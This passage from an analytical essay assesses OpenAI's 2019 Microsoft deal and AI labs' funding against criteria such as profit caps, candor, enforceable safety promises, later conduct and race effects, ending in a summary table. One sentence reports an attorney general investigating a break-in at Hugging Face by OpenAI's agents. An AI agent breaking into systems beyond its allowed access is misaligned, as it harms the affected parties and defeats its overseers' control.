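In 2019, OpenAI itself made its profit cap a standard for judging its good faith. In an interview quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, Altman explained the cap by imagining that AGI captured "all future value in the universe", which he said was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The letter's signatories wanted OpenAI to keep the cap and use everything above it to benefit humanity.

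Judging a cap requires comparing it with what the lab could plausibly earn, and finding out whether it rises over time and who gets the returns above it. Microsoft's cap does poorly by these criteria because it was high and would have grown by 20 percent a year. A cap also has little effect on investors' behavior until the lab is close to reaching it. An investor who has received $1 billion and may receive up to $20 billion wants revenue as much as any shareholder does.

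OpenAI objected that caps deter investors. In a court filing that the letter quotes, it said investors had insisted on the right to get their money back with interest if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. The signatories replied that OpenAI had not explained why doing so required ending nonprofit control. They were right that the two were separate, because in October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps but kept the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors.

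### Candor toward staff and donors

Amodei and Scott both raised concerns about candor. Amodei complained that Altman had misled colleagues about the merger provision, and Scott asked whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. In its defense, OpenAI says it warned investors that the mission came first, announced the capped-profit company publicly, and reported the change to California's attorney general. It also says the nonprofit received fair market value for the assets it transferred in 2019, based on an independent valuation the board requested. Karnofsky, who was on that board, thought the price was much too low.

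Observers can check what the lab told each group against the contract in force at the time. Outsiders could hardly do this before 2026, when Musk's lawsuit made many of the documents public. A lab that wants the public's trust could publish a summary of its funders' rights when it signs a contract.

Whistleblowing rules, which affect whether employees can raise an alarm when leaders aren't candid, are a rougher guide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, includes scores for the quality of these rules. Anthropic got 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. All three scored zero for checking whether the system works, such as by tracking the outcomes of reports or having an outsider audit the process. The experts also thought that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not always followed their own policies.

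A lab's candor about a deal shows more about how far to believe its leaders than about whether they accepted good terms. Secrecy about a contract can be innocent, since companies commonly keep commercial terms confidential and lawyers change drafts until the last day. Candor doesn't make a deal good, either; Amodei was frank with his staff about the risks of money from the Gulf states, and Anthropic took it anyway.

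### Who can enforce the safety promises

*Not for Private Gain* focused mainly on enforcement. Under the structure OpenAI had in April 2025, the attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to the mission. OpenAI's proposal would have let only shareholders sue over how directors balanced profit and the public benefit, and they would mostly have wanted more profit. The signatories asked who would have recourse if the new company did something clearly harmful to humanity.

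Lawfare wrote that OpenAI had in effect made a deal with California and Delaware to place its mission above profit. On this view, OpenAI could not trade away that earlier agreement in a deal with investors. According to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article critical of the company, no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been liable for failing to serve its public mission. A company can also give up its public benefit status. The Future of Life Institute notes that Musk's xAI did so, and that it was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court in May 2025, before the change became public.

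OpenAI answered the letter much as it had answered the twelve former employees, by comparing its new company to Anthropic and saying that some of its critics worked there. This was a poor reply to a question about enforcement. It was also wrong about these critics, since none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter worked at Anthropic, according to a note from the letter's organizers in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025).

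The signatories had asked for six protections and got part of what they wanted. As they had hoped, the attorneys general can now go to court over the mission. Directors must put the mission ahead of profit, but only on questions of safety and security. OpenAI still publishes its promise to help a rival, but the promise is hard to enforce. The profit caps are gone, and the nonprofit has no exclusive claim to AGI.

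One can apply this criterion by checking, for each promise, whether someone outside the company would learn of a breach, have the right to sue, and want to. The *AI Safety Index* uses a similar criterion, basing part of its governance grade on whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. Anthropic got a B for governance, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

Three of the four governance indicators behind these grades are about whistleblowing, and the experts could weigh the four as they liked, so the grades are not a verdict on the labs' funding. Two of the seven experts also had links to *Not for Private Gain*. Stuart Russell signed it, as did two representatives of Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded. The institute chose its experts partly for having no conflicts of interest, and the two may well have been fair, but OpenAI could reasonably say that they had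 already taken a side on its restructuring.

A lawsuit also takes years, while a company can release a model in a day, so a right to sue mainly helps if fear of being sued changes what directors do. California's attorney general has at least shown some willingness to act. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, his office is investigating the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Conduct after signing

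A lab's later behavior is the most direct evidence of whether it kept its mission. The fairest test is to compare what the lab promised when it took the money with what it did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

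Meta is on that list although it can fund AI from its own advertising profits. All four companies face the same competitors, so competition probably contributed more to the retreat than any one funder's demands did.

Observers can also judge labs against the practices that experts recommend. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society about 50 practices that labs might adopt. About 98 percent agreed that labs should have outsiders audit their models. On a scale from −2 to 2, people who worked at labs agreed with the 50 practices more strongly on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16). But when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence three years later, almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI let in its outside assessors only that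 November. Agreeing to a practice in a survey doesn't commit a lab to it, which is a good reason to judge labs by what they do.

A funder's interests might also affect which safety problems a lab studies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They reasoned that companies favor research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulations, or makes their products more useful. Of the papers, 39 percent were about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Only one paper involved building small examples of deceptive AI to test safety methods on, and none dealt with dangers from several AI systems interacting. The researchers expected both subjects to progress slowly without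 money from governments, universities or charities.

The pattern is suggestive, but 24 percent of the papers were about the inner workings of models, and that research helps sales less directly. The study also left out unpublished work and the labs' own values.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as misinformation or errors in medical and financial settings. They think commercial incentives help explain this, because a company has little reason to publicize its own products' failures. But the share was only 6 percent for the universities, whose researchers have no products to sell, so commercial incentives can't explain most of the neglect. Part of the reason may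 be that only companies have the data, as they also point out.

*OpenAI Report Card* looks at the leaders' own financial interests. It says Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares. Because these conflicts of interest don't involve Microsoft, a lab could become independent of its main funder and still have leaders who profit from its decisions.

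The report card's tone is a reason for some caution. It calls Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board a last-minute step, although OpenAI appointed him six weeks before the deadline and he is a leading safety researcher. Judging conduct also requires separating the effect of the money from everything else that happened at the lab, and the verdict comes too late to help the people who had to decide whether to sign.

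### Effect on the race between labs

A deal can do harm by making other labs hurry, even if it leaves the lab's own mission intact. OpenAI's charter warned of this kind of race, and experts in the *AI Safety Index* see one now. They criticized safety policies that let a company relax its rules when competitors have weaker ones, because this encourages "a collective race to the bottom".

Harm of this kind raises *q*, the chance of staying faithful that Lantern needs to justify the deal. Suppose the deal speeds up every competitor and does 0.05 of harm whether or not Lantern stays faithful. If an unfaithful Lantern is otherwise harmless, the threshold for *q* rises from 9.5 percent to (0.019 + 0.05) ÷ 0.20 = 34.5 percent. If an unfaithful Lantern does as much harm as a faithful one does good, the threshold rises from 54.5 to 67 percent.

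Nobody knows how much a deal affects rival labs, because outsiders can compare rivals' spending and release dates before and after it but can't observe what they would have done without it. Defenders often add that if a careful American lab slows down, a Chinese one may win. *Not for Private Gain* answers this well by pointing out that OpenAI is not the only American lab at the frontier, so if it cared mainly about beating China, it could give its computers and staff to another one.

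Refusing or breaking a deal can also speed up the race. Hetzner reported that during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that if the company failed, its teams would scatter and "the net result of that is more competition". Something like this had already happened on a smaller scale when Amodei's group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

### The 2019 deal under each criterion

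The criteria are not equally important, so adding up a score for the 2019 deal would be misleading. A deal could do well on eight of them and still be a mistake if it made the AI race much more dangerous. In addition, some of the entries below are facts that both sides accept, while others depend on guesses about what would have happened without Microsoft.

| Criterion | OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft | What people dispute |
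|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Donations and discounts could not pay for frontier models. | Whether OpenAI had to be at the frontier, and whether it had to accept these terms |
| Who can block or remove whom | The nonprofit's board chose the chief executive, and Microsoft could veto mergers and changes of structure. | Whether the veto amounted to control |
| Whether the lab can get out | OpenAI could not leave alone, but the companies rewrote the deal in 2025 and 2026. | Whether the public lost more than it gained from the changes |
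| Dependence on one supplier | Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. | Little, though Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI |
| Limits on profit | Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion. | Whether so high a cap limited anything |
| Candor toward staff and donors | OpenAI announced the profit cap but not Microsoft's veto. | What Altman knew about the merger provision, and what donors understood |
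| Who can enforce the promises | The nonprofit's directors and two attorneys general could. | Whether donors could too, and whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust |
| Conduct after signing | OpenAI chased a revenue target in 2022 and checked possible directors with Microsoft in 2023. | How much of its later conduct was due to Microsoft's money |
| Effect on the race | Google faced a well-funded competitor sooner. | Whether that made AI safer or more dangerous |
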